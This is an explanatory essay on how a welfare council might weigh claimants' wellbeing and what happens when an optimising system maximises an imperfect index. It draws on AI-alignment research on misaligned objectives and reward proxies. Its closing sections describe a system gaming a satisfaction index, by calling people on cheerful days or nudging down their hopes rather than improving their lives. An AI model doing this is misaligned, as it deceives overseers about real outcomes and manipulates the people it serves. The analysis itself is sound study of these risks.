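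Refusing all comparisons between people also has drawbacks. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a rule for combining people's rankings of the options, using only those rankings, cannot satisfy a short list of mild conditions unless one person dictates the result. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way around this is to use more information, including comparisons between people. The economist Kevin Roberts points out that there are methods for estimating such information if it is missing but not impossible in principle. The calibration questions about dark circles are an attempt at this. Kaminitz observes in *Happiness Studies and the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Satisfaction* that the use of satisfaction surveys in policy has turned the difficulty of comparing people from a theoretical obstacle into a real one.

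### What each rule has to compare

How much comparability the council needs depends on its rule for dividing the help. The utilitarian sum adds up everyone's wellbeing, written u, and ranks outcomes by the total:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

With one package of support to give, this means choosing whoever gains most. Joan's habit of reporting ten points too few doesn't affect her measured gain, but Arthur's narrow range makes his look smaller than it is. Suppose the council asked them both and measured a gain of 12 points for her and 9 for him. Arthur's answers move by only 0.6 of a point for every point on the common scale, so his real gain is 15. The council would give the support to Joan, although Arthur would gain more from it.

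Maximin ranks outcomes by the wellbeing of the worst-off person, W = min(u₁, …, uₙ). It is usually associated with John Rawls, although he applied the idea to income, opportunities and similar goods, not to wellbeing. Under maximin, the council has to compare people's levels of wellbeing but can ignore the size of gains, except to check that the worst-off person gains something. Joan's constant shift can therefore change who counts as worst off. If she reports 40 and Arthur reports 27, but she habitually reports 15 points too many, her true level is 25 and she is the worse off of the two.

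Prioritarianism, which Derek Parfit defended, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The usual formula is W = g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ), where g always rises but flattens as wellbeing increases. An extra point of wellbeing for Arthur adds more to W when he is at 27 than when he is at 60. This would be true even if he were the only claimant, because the gap between him and Joan doesn't matter in itself. To apply this rule, the council has to compare both the levels of claimants' wellbeing and the gains they would receive.

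Sufficiency is the view that what matters is whether people have enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended it in 1987 against the idea that equality matters in itself. A council that held this view would need a threshold that means the same thing for everybody, and would have to decide whether to count the people below it or measure how far below it they are.

### Three claimants and one package

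Most applied work on prioritarian rules uses a formula that the economist Anthony Atkinson published in 1970. It contains one adjustable number, the inequality-aversion parameter ε:

W = Σ uᵢ^(1 − ε) / (1 − ε), or W = Σ ln uᵢ when ε = 1

When ε is 0, the formula is the utilitarian sum. As ε increases, gains to people at the bottom count for more, and as ε approaches infinity, the formula approaches maximin. A small gain to someone at level u has a person weight of u^(−ε). A small gain to a person at 2 thus counts 3.5 times as much as the same gain to a person at 7 when ε is 1, and about 12 times as much when ε is 2.

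Three invented claimants, P, Q and R, want the only package. The table shows how much W would rise depending on who got it. With ε at 2, each person's term in the formula is −1/u, so the rise is the recipient's 1/u before getting the package minus their 1/u after.

| | Before | After | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 | ln(3/2) = 0.405 | 1/2 − 1/3 = **0.167** |
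| Q | 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 − 4 = 2.5 | ln(6.5/4) = **0.486** | 1/4 − 1/6.5 = 0.096 |
| R | 7 | 10 | 10 − 7 = **3** | ln(10/7) = 0.357 | 1/7 − 1/10 = 0.043 |

R gets the package when the parameter is 0, Q when it is 1 and P when it is 2. A different respectable theory supports each claimant, and measuring P, Q or R further would not settle which theory is right. But the council need not agree on an exact parameter, because Q comes first for any value from just under 0.4 to about 1.25. Members who would choose 0.5 and members who would choose 1.2 can all vote for Q.

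The sufficiency view gives equally varied results, depending on the threshold. If the council wants as many people as possible to reach the line, it helps P when the line is at 3, Q when it is at 5 and R when it is at 8. If it instead wants to reduce total shortfall and the line is at 5, P and Q tie, because the package would cut either P's shortfall from 3 to 2 or Q's from 1 to 0. Squaring the shortfalls first breaks the tie in P's favour, since 9 − 4 is more than 1 − 0. Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2023), in *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*, describe a standard family of poverty measures that raise each person's shortfall to a power in this way. Increasing the exponent shifts priority from people just below the line to the poorest.

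Atkinson's formula also needs a meaningful zero. Suppose the questionnaire's designer had started the scale at 5 instead of 0, so that P goes from 7 to 8, Q from 9 to 11.5 and R from 12 to 15. Nobody's situation or gain has changed, yet with ε at 2 the package now goes to Q, because 1/9 − 1/11.5 is 0.024 and 1/7 − 1/8 is only 0.018. Zero income means no money, but zero on a questionnaire score is often just where the designer began counting. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) describes an alternative, due to Serge-Christophe Kolm, in which adding the same number of points to everyone never changes the order of the outcomes. It would suit a council that trusted the spacing of the points on its scale but not the position of zero.

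Person weights also change how an agency should judge its mistakes. Many poor countries choose recipients of cash transfers by predicting each household's living standard from things that are easy to check, such as its size and housing. These predictions are usually judged by the share of households they classify correctly. Dietrich and colleagues instead weight each error with Atkinson's formula, using the poverty line as the reference point. With the parameter at 2, wrongly excluding a household at a third of the poverty line counts nine times as much as excluding one just below the line. A more accurate model can therefore do more harm if its remaining errors fall on poorer people. In case studies from Malawi and Tanzania, they found that biased data accounted for up to half of the welfare lost through targeting errors, and that small households were more likely to be misclassified as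 not poor.

### Greatest need or greatest gain

In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, Das (2022) draws on the political theorist Jon Elster for three principles that institutions have used to choose between people like P and R. Homelessness services in most of the United States try to help whoever is worst off before getting help. Some selective public schools admit the pupils who will be best off afterwards, even if the school adds little. Battlefield medics help whoever will improve most, so they pass over both the lightly wounded and those they can't save. P would get priority under the first principle and R under the other two.

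Thomas Nagel uses the example of a family with two children to argue for giving priority to the worst off. One child is healthy and happy, and the other has a painful disability. The parents can move to a city, where the disabled child would get treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel thought it was still more urgent to help the disabled child. Many readers agree, but a utilitarian sum can't reflect that judgement because it gives no extra weight to gains for people who are worse off.

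David Wiggins argued that needing something means that one will be seriously harmed without it. On that account R, at 7, may have no claim of need to the package, however much R would enjoy it. In a 1990 essay on fairness, John Broome distinguished a claim, which is a duty owed to a particular person, from other reasons for giving that person something. He held that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When a good cannot be divided, a lottery can be fairer than giving it to the person with the strongest claim, because it also gives the others a chance, which the runner-up never gets if a council always picks the highest score.

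But strict priority for the worst off can deprive others of a lot of benefit. Suppose more packages arrive, and each raises P by only a tenth of a point. P remains the worst off after ten of them, so a council that follows maximin keeps helping P while Q gets nothing. An agency that always pursues the greatest gain instead neglects the people who are hardest to help. Das notes that transplant services commonly put sicker patients first, even where treating healthier ones earlier might produce better results overall. He explains that leaving the sickest behind would make people feel that society could abandon anyone. He also cites his own work with colleagues, in which putting the greatest gain first often sacrificed less total benefit than putting the most vulnerable first. This may be why people accept triage in short emergencies.

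Experiments suggest that most people give priority to need, within limits. In a study published in 1984, Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel asked applicants to the Hebrew University to divide twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados between two men, Jones and Smith, who wanted the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones could extract 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, while Smith could extract 50 from either. About four in five respondents gave Jones eight grapefruit and Smith the rest, so that each man got 800 milligrams. Giving Jones all the grapefruit would have produced a total of 1,800 milligrams instead of 1,600. When Yaari and Bar-Hillel made Smith's body less efficient, so that Jones had to give up more fruit for the two to get equal amounts of the vitamin, fewer people insisted on equality. Even fewer did when the numbers represented how much the men liked the fruit.

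The reason for the need matters as well. In a German survey reported by Alexander Max Bauer and colleagues in 2022, respondents divided firewood between two imaginary people, one of whom might need more heat or be worse at chopping wood. Respondents gave the needier person more than that person had contributed, but they gave less to people who were responsible for their own disadvantage. None of the welfare functions above could reproduce this pattern, because they depend only on how well off people are, not on how they got there. An agency would have to account for responsibility separately, and it might well decide that an assessor cannot judge in an hour whose fault an illness is. Surveys like this are evidence of what the public would accept, but they don't show that the public is right.

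### Tiers, shares and weighted sums

Agencies often sort claimants into ranked tiers instead of assigning person weights. If the tiers are strict, everyone in the top tier gets help before anyone in the second. This amounts to giving people in the top tier infinite weight relative to those in the second, because no gain in the second tier, however large, can outweigh the smallest gain in the first.

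Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare strict tiers with what they call weighted prioritisation, which reserves a fixed share of the budget for each group. This differs from a weighted sum of benefits. If a group of n people has a share s of a budget of B packages, each member's chance of getting one is sB/n, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the council has 100 packages, 80 people in the top group and 200 in the second. Under strict tiers, all 80 get a package and the second group competes for the remaining 20, so each person in it has a 10 per cent chance. If 20 more people join the top group, that chance drops to zero. If the council instead reserves 70 per cent of the packages for the top group and 30 per cent for the second, people in the second group have a 15 per cent chance however many join the top group, but some people in the top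 group go without.

Unlike both, a weighted sum multiplies each person's gain by a weight for that person, as the council did for Joan and Arthur. If P's gains count double, P's one point is worth 2 and still loses to R's 3. If they count four times, it is worth 4 and P wins. Someone in the second group can therefore overtake someone in the first if their gain is large enough. Tiers and fixed shares ignore the size of the gain, which makes them easier to explain and to run without good estimates of benefit, but they can give a place to someone it barely helps.

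Moon and Guha focus on how scarce help is divided between groups that differ in some other respect, such as ethnicity or immigration status. They measure the gap between two such groups both as a difference and as a ratio. If 40 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another get help, the difference is 39 points and the ratio is 40. If a slightly larger budget raises both rates by one point, the difference stays at 39 points but the ratio falls to about 20. Under strict tiers, the ratio can become extremely large when the budget is small and one group is rare in the top tier. Policymakers who look at differences could miss this, while the people waiting for help are more likely to notice the ratio.

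Moon and Guha illustrate the argument with figures from October 2024 on the homeless population of a large North American city, assuming that families come before single adults. If only 5 per cent of people could be housed, strict tiers would give refugee claimants a 5.5 per cent chance of a place and others 4.4 per cent, because a larger share of the refugee claimants are in families. That makes refugee claimants 26 per cent more likely to get a place. Reserving 70 per cent of places for families and 30 per cent for single adults would cut the gap to 13 per cent. This difference is real but modest, and Moon and Guha chose the 70/30 split arbitrarily. They also assume that any places a group can't use stay empty, which few agencies would tolerate. Their mathematics establishes how bad the ratio can get under strict tiers, but finding out how bad it usually gets would require data on actual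 programmes.

### The values implied by an existing programme

An agency that has never stated its person weights may still have acted as if it had some. If the council gives its package to P, who gains 1 point, and not to R, who gains 3, it is acting as though P's points were worth at least three times R's. If it gives the package to R, it may favour R, or it may just have noticed that R gains more. An observer has to know the gains to tell these apart.

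Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, turned this reasoning into a statistical method and tried it on PROGRESA, a programme of cash payments to poor families that the Mexican government began in 1997. Within poor villages, PROGRESA ranked households by a poverty score. The government also randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998 and made the rest wait until 2000, which allowed researchers to measure the effects of the payments.

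The method has two steps. The first estimates how much each kind of household gained in consumption, in days of child sickness and in missed school days. The second assumes that the value of enrolling a household takes the form

value = w × (b₁ × change in consumption + b₂ × change in sickness + b₃ × change in missed school + a)

where w is the household's person weight, the b's are the values of the three outcomes, and a is the value of handing over the money whatever it achieves. A computer then searches for the w, b and a that make the actual ranking of 7,767 households most likely. To separate the weights from the benefits, the researchers need some characteristics that affect how much a household gains but that the government had no reason to favour. They used fine details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34.

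PROGRESA put indigenous households well up the list, but those households also gained much more from the money. After allowing for this, Björkegren and colleagues estimate that the ranking gave a gain to an indigenous household about 17 per cent less weight than the same gain to another household. Poorer, larger and less educated households got extra weight. About 55 per cent of the programme's implied value came from handing over the money, about 45 per cent from higher consumption, and less than 1 per cent from health and schooling, although PROGRESA's official documents emphasised both.

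The researchers then considered how other values would have changed the ranking. If the government had cared only about school attendance, it should have favoured richer households, whose children's attendance responded more. Counting everyone's gains equally would have moved indigenous households further up the list. The researchers also surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023 and compared their answers with the ranking. The median answers gave indigenous households slightly more weight than others, and placed more value on children's health than the programme had. A revised poverty score that the government adopted in 2003 also implied a small positive weight for indigenous households, but less extra weight for the poor.

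A government can learn something new about its own policy from these recovered weights, but they need careful reading. The negative weight on indigenous households depends on measuring consumption in logarithms, which makes an extra peso count for more in a poor household. When the researchers used plain pesos, the weight became positive, though still much smaller than the ranking alone would suggest. The results could also misrepresent officials' motives. If officials favoured households for a hardship that the survey didn't record, and those households also happened to gain more consumption, the results would wrongly suggest that officials cared about consumption.

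Perhaps nobody in the Mexican government ever chose these weights. Officials built the score to predict which households were poor, before they knew how much each would gain. Björkegren and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as the values consistent with the policy, and suggest that policymakers who dislike those values should change the policy.

Even perfectly accurate estimates wouldn't justify the weights. If a welfare office had quietly turned away one ethnic group, the same method would produce a low weight for that group, and an algorithm that adopted the weight would continue the practice. To defend a person weight, the council needs a reason why one person's gain should count for more, such as how badly off that person is, and years of past practice don't provide one. Public procedures should settle whether the council has the authority to choose the weights.

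### Priority for job seekers with poor prospects

Giving priority to the worst off usually means accepting a smaller total, but how much smaller depends on who gains. Körtner and Bach (2026), in *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching*, estimated this loss using records of 62,475 people aged 24 to 55 who registered as unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. Caseworkers had assigned some of them to computer courses, language courses, vocational training or job-search assistance, and the rest had done none of these.

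Körtner and Bach used machine learning to predict how many months each person would work under each of the five options. They then had a computer reassign everyone to maximise Atkinson's formula, using predicted months of work in place of wellbeing. No programme could have more places than it had in reality. The table shows the average gain in months of work compared with giving nobody a programme. The quarters are ranked by how much people would have worked without a programme.

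| ε | Quarter with worst prospects | Second | Third | Quarter with best prospects | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.91 | 1.02 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 2.27 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 2.48 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.85 |

Raising the parameter from 0 to 1 gives the people with the worst prospects more than half a month of extra work each, but the average job seeker works about a day and a half less. Most people keep the same assignment. About 14 per cent of those in the bottom quarter switch, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of those in the top quarter.

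The sacrifice is small because these programmes mostly helped the people who needed them most. Vocational training added an estimated 6.4 months of work in the bottom quarter and slightly reduced work in the top quarter, so even a planner who cared only about the total would assign many disadvantaged people to it. In further simulations, Körtner and Bach changed who benefited, and the sacrifice grew when the largest gains went to people with good prospects. An agency therefore can't assume from the Swiss figures that the sacrifice would be small for a different programme. Giving the worst off priority also doesn't make an ineffective programme work. Job-search assistance reduced employment on average, and an algorithm that gave the worst off first claim on it would have done most of them little good.

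The formula changed the gains of each group more than it changed the overall average. It took no account of nationality, yet the average gain for foreign citizens whose native language was not German, French or Italian rose from 1.09 to 1.47 months, while the gain for everyone else fell from 0.84 to 0.64. A prioritarian would welcome this, because the first group had worse prospects. Someone who thinks an agency should benefit both groups equally would object that the gap in gains widened.

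No one moved to a different programme. The same predictions determined both the new assignments and the estimated results, so errors in the predictions would affect both, and the published margins of error don't include that uncertainty. The estimates also assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the caseworkers' choices and people's chances of finding work. The direction of the shift follows from the formula and is hardly in doubt, but the claim that it loses only a day and a half of work is less certain. Months of work are also only one part of a person's wellbeing.

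### What a learning algorithm can guarantee

All these calculations need estimates of how much each person would gain, and an agency that starts without them could learn as it goes. Pardeshi and colleagues study an agency that hands out k identical resources among the same n people in every round. It doesn't know each person's average benefit, but it observes the benefit to those it helps. Its designers have chosen its social welfare function in advance.

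Their algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate for each person: the highest average benefit that is plausible given the observations so far. In each round, it calculates what chance of receiving help each person should have to maximise welfare if those estimates were true. It then selects recipients at random using those chances and updates its estimates. A person with few observations gets a generous estimate and often a better chance of receiving help.

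The researchers prove an upper bound on regret, which is the total welfare lost compared with an agency that knew the true benefits from the start. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret after T rounds is at most about n + √(nkT). Over a long period, four times as many rounds only double this bound, so the bound on the average loss per round halves. No algorithm could do much better in the worst case. The researchers also show how to give the agency a range for the best welfare it could achieve. This range stays valid whenever the agency checks it, so the agency can stop early without invalidating the statistics. The range requires only that welfare never falls when somebody benefits more. The bound on regret also requires that small changes in benefits cause only limited changes in welfare.

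These guarantees are strong, but they assume that each person's average benefit never changes. The researchers tested the algorithm on 50 simulated people in runs of 1,000 to 256,000 rounds. A council that allocated help once a week would take nineteen years to reach the thousandth round, when Joan would be 100. Pardeshi and colleagues also acknowledge that real benefits may be hard to elicit, unstable or contested, and that setting the welfare function's parameters is a normative judgement that should involve the people affected. The proof holds whether the function gives Arthur ten times Joan's weight or a tenth of it.

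The basic version also ignores how people were doing before, because it treats anyone who gets no help as having a wellbeing of zero, though the researchers expect that they could extend it. Suppose the council used its maximin setting for P, Q and R, with one package in each round. The algorithm would equalise their expected gains, and once it had learned the true benefits it would give P a 58 per cent chance, Q 23 per cent and R 19 per cent. P would have the best chance, as an advocate for the worst off would want, but only because P gains least from the package. If P had started at 9 instead of 2 and still gained one point, P's chance would be the same.

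## Why the index stops tracking wellbeing when it is maximised

The guarantees for that learning algorithm apply to the benefits an agency records, usually as a score. Even if Joan and Arthur answer honestly, no assessor distorts a result, and everyone in the town accepts the council's weights, a system that strongly optimises the index can still make it a less accurate measure of their wellbeing.

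Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects by how they arise. The adversarial form requires other people with their own goals, such as claimants who exaggerate. The regressional, extremal and causal forms require only a proxy and someone who optimises it.

### Choosing a high score also chooses error

In the regressional form, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. Suppose the council's scores have a reliability of 0.6, meaning that 60 per cent of their variance comes from real differences between people and the rest from accidents such as a bad morning or a hurried assessor. If both parts are normally distributed and independent, the best estimate of someone's true distance from the average is 0.6 times the measured distance. For a claimant who scores 20 points above average, that estimate is 12 points, with the other 8 attributed to luck. People with very high scores tend to have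 errors that raised their scores, even though the questionnaire is unbiased.

The same thing happens when a system chooses between schemes. Suppose the measured effects of different visiting schedules have a standard deviation of 5 points and the same reliability. On average, the highest-scoring of 10 schedules will measure 7.7 points above the mean, and its real effect will be 4.6 points above the mean. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the figures are 16.2 and 9.7. The wider search is worth doing because it doubles the real benefit, but it also increases the council's overestimate from about 3 points to 6.5.

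This problem is worse when the council has measured some options less reliably than others. Suppose one scheme, tried on a dozen people, scores 20 points above average with a reliability of 0.3, so its expected true advantage is 6 points. Another, tried on several hundred, scores 12 points above average with a reliability of 0.9, so its expected true advantage is 10.8 points. A system that chooses the highest score picks the first scheme, even though the second has the larger expected benefit. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional form the most fundamental because it occurs with any inexact measure.

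### Leaving the range of the evidence

The extremal form appears when optimisation pushes people into circumstances unlike those in which the link between measure and goal was observed. Suppose the true benefit of v visits a week is 5v − 0.5v² points, which peaks at 12.5 points with five visits. People who get zero, one or two visits gain 0, 4.5 and 8 points. An analyst with data only on these people could fit a straight line of 4 points a visit and be at most half a point off. The line predicts 40 points from ten visits a week, but the true benefit of ten visits is zero.

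In that example the relationship was the same throughout, and the analyst had seen too little of it. The relationship can also change at some point. Extra paid help may steadily improve Arthur's life until his daughter, who has been doing the rest, hands over completely. After that, each paid hour replaces an hour with her. Measurement can fail at the extremes too. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. Similarly, someone who already gives the top answer of 10 on a satisfaction scale can't report an improvement.

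### Acting on the wrong cause

The causal form appears when the council intervenes. Suppose residents who go to a lunch club have higher wellbeing, mainly because good health helps them both get there and enjoy life. Attendance is then a reasonable indicator of wellbeing as long as the council doesn't try to raise it. If the council takes everybody to the club by minibus, attendance rises far more than wellbeing and no longer shows who is well.

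The council could also interfere with a link between wellbeing and the measure. Contented residents ring the helpline less, so the council can partly infer contentment from the number of calls. If it shortens the helpline's opening hours, calls fall but nobody is happier. Or the council could act on health, which affects both attendance and wellbeing. A programme that brought everyone to the same good level of health would improve people's lives, but most of any remaining link between attendance and wellbeing would be due to chance, so the council could no longer use attendance to find people who were struggling.

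The index can stop tracking wellbeing even when the model used to maximise it is correct. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to place windmills. The model may be entirely correct, but enough windmills in one area will slow the wind.

### A model with two dimensions

An invented model shows how these effects build up when an index leaves something out. A council has 100 hours to divide between x hours of practical care and y hours of company. Wellbeing is √x + √y, so each extra hour of either kind adds less than the one before. The index counts only practical care.

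| Hours of care (and the index) | Hours of company | True wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.42 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.42 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.65 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

The index and wellbeing rise together until care reaches 50 hours. After that wellbeing falls, but the index keeps rising because every hour moved to care still adds one point. Most of the loss comes in the last ten hours, which lower wellbeing by 2.65 units, compared with 1.49 for the move from 50 hours to 90. A council that went from 20 hours of care to 80 would quadruple its index and end with the same wellbeing it started with.

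Suppose instead that the index includes both dimensions but gives care twice its proper weight, so that the council maximises 2√x + √y. The council should move hours to care until an extra hour of either care or company would raise the index by the same amount. That happens when √x is twice √y, at x = 80 and y = 20. Wellbeing is then 13.42, about 5 per cent below the best possible. Even if care had ten times its proper weight, the loss would be only 23 per cent, because the council would still keep about one hour for company.

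A linear index with the same weights, 2x + y, gives a very different result. Moving an hour from company to care always adds a point, however little company is left, so the system raises x to 100 and loses 29 per cent. It would do the same with weights of 1.01 and 1. In this model, leaving out diminishing returns does much more harm than getting a weight wrong.

The council's index for Joan and Arthur is also a weighted average, but maximising it doesn't necessarily lead to the same extreme. It averages need scores, and if each extra hour of help improves a score by less than the one before, the scores already reflect diminishing returns. The danger is greater when an agency measures and adds up what it delivers, such as hours or visits.

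### What the theorems on omitted dimensions assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about one-sided indexes. They describe the world as a list of attributes and assume that a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses more of them. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A machine maximises an objective that rises with some of the attributes and omits at least one.

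Their first result is that if this process settles, every attribute left out of the index ends at its minimum. If the person still had some company, the machine could raise its score by taking a little of it away and spending the freed resources on care, so the process would not have settled.

An omitted attribute at its floor need not be a disaster, so the second result concerns how badly off the person can become. Suppose that changing the attributes far enough in any direction either breaks the resource limit or makes the person badly off. This is usually true if each extra unit of an attribute adds less wellbeing or uses more resources than the last. Then the machine eventually pushes wellbeing below any given level, whatever optimisation method it uses, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. In the two-dimensional model, the loss stopped at 29 per cent because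 company could not fall below zero and a life without it was still worth 10. If wellbeing were ln x + ln y, it would fall without limit as company ran out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the wellbeing of the community, but measure only the first two. As the algorithm maximises those two, overall value rises, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same happens whichever two of the four they measure.

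Neth thinks the second theorem is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. It is too weak because the floor it depends on may not be low enough to leave people worse off. In the two-dimensional model, a wasteful council that uses only 40 of its hours, 20 on each kind of help, produces wellbeing of 8.94. If it then maximises the one-sided index, wellbeing rises to 10, so residents are better off even though they lose all their company. The theorem is too strong because its condition rules out any account of wellbeing with a lowest possible value, and proxies can obviously do harm even if there is a limit to how bad a life can get.

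Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute omitted from the proxy is above its floor today and every attainable situation with that attribute at its floor would be worse than today's. If this holds, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem implies that maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. A council that starts with 20 hours of care and 80 of company meets the condition, since 13.42 is more than 10, but the wasteful council does not. A one-sided target may therefore help a very poor service and harm a tolerable one, so an agency has to know which kind it runs.

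He also finds that, compared with the best possible division of hours, the one-sided index lowers wellbeing by 4.14 units whichever council adopts it. Compared with the starting point, it lowers wellbeing by 3.42 units for the first council and raises it by 1.06 for the wasteful one. Only the comparison with the best division shows how much it is worth to measure company properly. The council should do so if the measuring itself lowers wellbeing by less than 4.14 units.

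The theorems give strong reason not to let a system maximise an incomplete index to the very end with nobody watching what it omits, but much less reason to avoid using such an index for modest improvements. They describe what happens in the long run and, as Neth acknowledges, don't show how soon it happens. In the table, the council had moved three quarters of its hours of company to care and was still no worse off than at the start. The theorems also assume that cutting an omitted attribute always frees something for the measured ones. A carer who chats while she helps Joan dress provides company and care at once, so cutting the chat frees time only if it slows her down. If it does, a system that maximises the number of people dressed per hour will cut it.

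### When a few errors are very large

In the regressional examples, harder selection kept finding better schemes. This depended on the noise being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. With heavy-tailed noise, large errors are much more common, and the top-ranked schemes can be mostly those with large errors.

Suppose an agency has scores for 100,000 possible schemes, whose true effects are spread evenly from 0 to 10 points. The scores are accurate, except that a data fault has added between 50 and 5,000 points to the scores of 100 schemes at random. If the agency picks the top 1 per cent, it gets the 100 faulty schemes and the 900 best of the others, with an average true effect of about 9.5. If it picks the top 0.1 per cent, it gets only the faulty schemes, whose average true effect is 5, the same as if it had chosen at random.

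*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a measure M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the error, to find what happens to G among the options with the highest M. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between M and G among the selected options fades very slowly as selection gets stricter, and the goal keeps improving. When the goal has an upper and a lower limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, the goal improves up to a point and then stays there. When the error follows a power law, which has a heavier tail, the goal improves at first but then falls back to its average without selection, and during that fall higher scores go with worse outcomes.

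They derive a rough limit for heavy-tailed errors. Selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal, can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, which most survey researchers would consider excellent, that fraction is nearly half. With 0.99 it is 14 per cent, and safely choosing the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit can be far too cautious when the goal itself has a heavy tail. In one such case the formula gave a limit of one option in 256, but selection became counterproductive only at about one in four million.

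In the cases with a limited goal, selection at worst becomes useless, as long as the error is unrelated to the goal. To get unlimited harm, El-Mhamdi and Hoang need an error that depends on the goal. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thicker where outcomes are worse. The highest scores then come increasingly from the worst outcomes, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit. A milder version of this could happen to an agency whose records are most erratic for the people who are worst off.

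*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to two cases in which the error is related to the goal. In the first, both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. Optimising the measure then still improves the goal, however the two are related, but the relation changes the rate of improvement. Suppose that, in the scores with reliability 0.6, the true values have a variance of 60 and the errors a variance of 40. With unrelated errors, a score 20 points above average predicted a true value 12 points above average. If people who are better off also tend to overstate how well they are, with a covariance of 20, the predicted figure falls to 11.4. If they tend to understate it, with a covariance of −20, it rises to 13.3.

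In the second case, large errors occur mostly where the goal is low, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, it does so faster when the error's tail is thinner. Doubling the score an option must reach cuts the expected goal to a quarter for one fairly heavy tail and to a sixteenth for a thinner one. This example was chosen to be tractable and isn't a general law, but it shows that to judge the danger, an agency has to find out whose scores are wrong as well as how large the errors are.

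If true wellbeing fits on a scale from 0 to 10, no answer on that scale can be wrong by more than 10 points, so heavy tails are a bigger threat to figures without a ceiling, such as projected savings or effects estimated from tiny trials. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, more speculatively, that limiting the measure's range may not be enough. If a life can go much worse than the questionnaire can register, a middling score may hide a catastrophe and be wrong by the full size of it.

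### How often it happens in simulations

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examines how common such reversals are. Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much reward as possible. The researchers generated many small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, and gave each a true reward. They then made proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of a second, randomly chosen reward. For each proxy, they increased the optimisation pressure step by step, from nearly random behaviour to the best possible pursuit of the proxy, and recorded the true reward.

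In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. This was more likely when the proxy was further from the true reward. Systems that gave less weight to the future had smaller drops. The percentage depends on the worlds and proxies the researchers chose to generate, so it can't be used as a forecast for a welfare agency. But it is evidence against the idea that maximising an imperfect measure nearly always ends in such a reversal.

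Their explanation is geometric, and a walker in a fenced field illustrates it. She wants to go as far north as she can but has been told to head north-east. In the open, every step north-east also takes her north. Then she meets a fence that runs east-south-east. She follows it because each metre still adds 38 centimetres to her progress north-east, but it also takes her 38 centimetres south. Limits on what a system can do act like the fence, and the system meets more of them the harder it optimises.

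The resulting stopping rule needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true goal. The trainer stops when progress per step falls below the sine of that angle. The walker's angle is 45 degrees, which has a sine of 0.71. In the field she gains a full metre for each metre walked, so she continues. At the fence she would gain 0.38, so she stops. But a walker who really wanted to go east would have had the same instructions and angle, and would have done well to follow the fence. The rule stops both walkers because it guards against loss whichever goal within the permitted angle is the true one.

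In the experiments the rule prevented every drop, but the average loss of reward was between 10 and 44 per cent, depending on the size and type of world. If the limit on the angle is too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule. To set that limit, the council would need to know how far its index might be from wellbeing. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that costly expert judgement of the true reward could be used to estimate this. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places their paper among several that propose limiting optimisation to protect against badly specified objectives.

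### Raising the answer without improving the life

A system has other ways to raise an index built on satisfaction. Joan's answer depends on her circumstances, but also on what she hopes for and how she turns a feeling into a number. The system can raise her answer by changing any of these.

The self-reported score is usually the cheapest thing to change, since the system only has to ring Joan on a cheerful day. If her answers vary between 5 and 8 with her mood and average 6.5, ringing at the right time can raise her score by 1.5 points, while a weekly visitor at £40 might raise it by only one.

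Changing what Joan hopes for is harder to detect. People who adapt to hardship lower their hopes on their own, and a system could learn to encourage this by steering her towards things she can easily get. But an agency can't just forbid its system to influence what people want, because that would also stop it from persuading Joan to try a day centre she had dismissed, which may well be kind.

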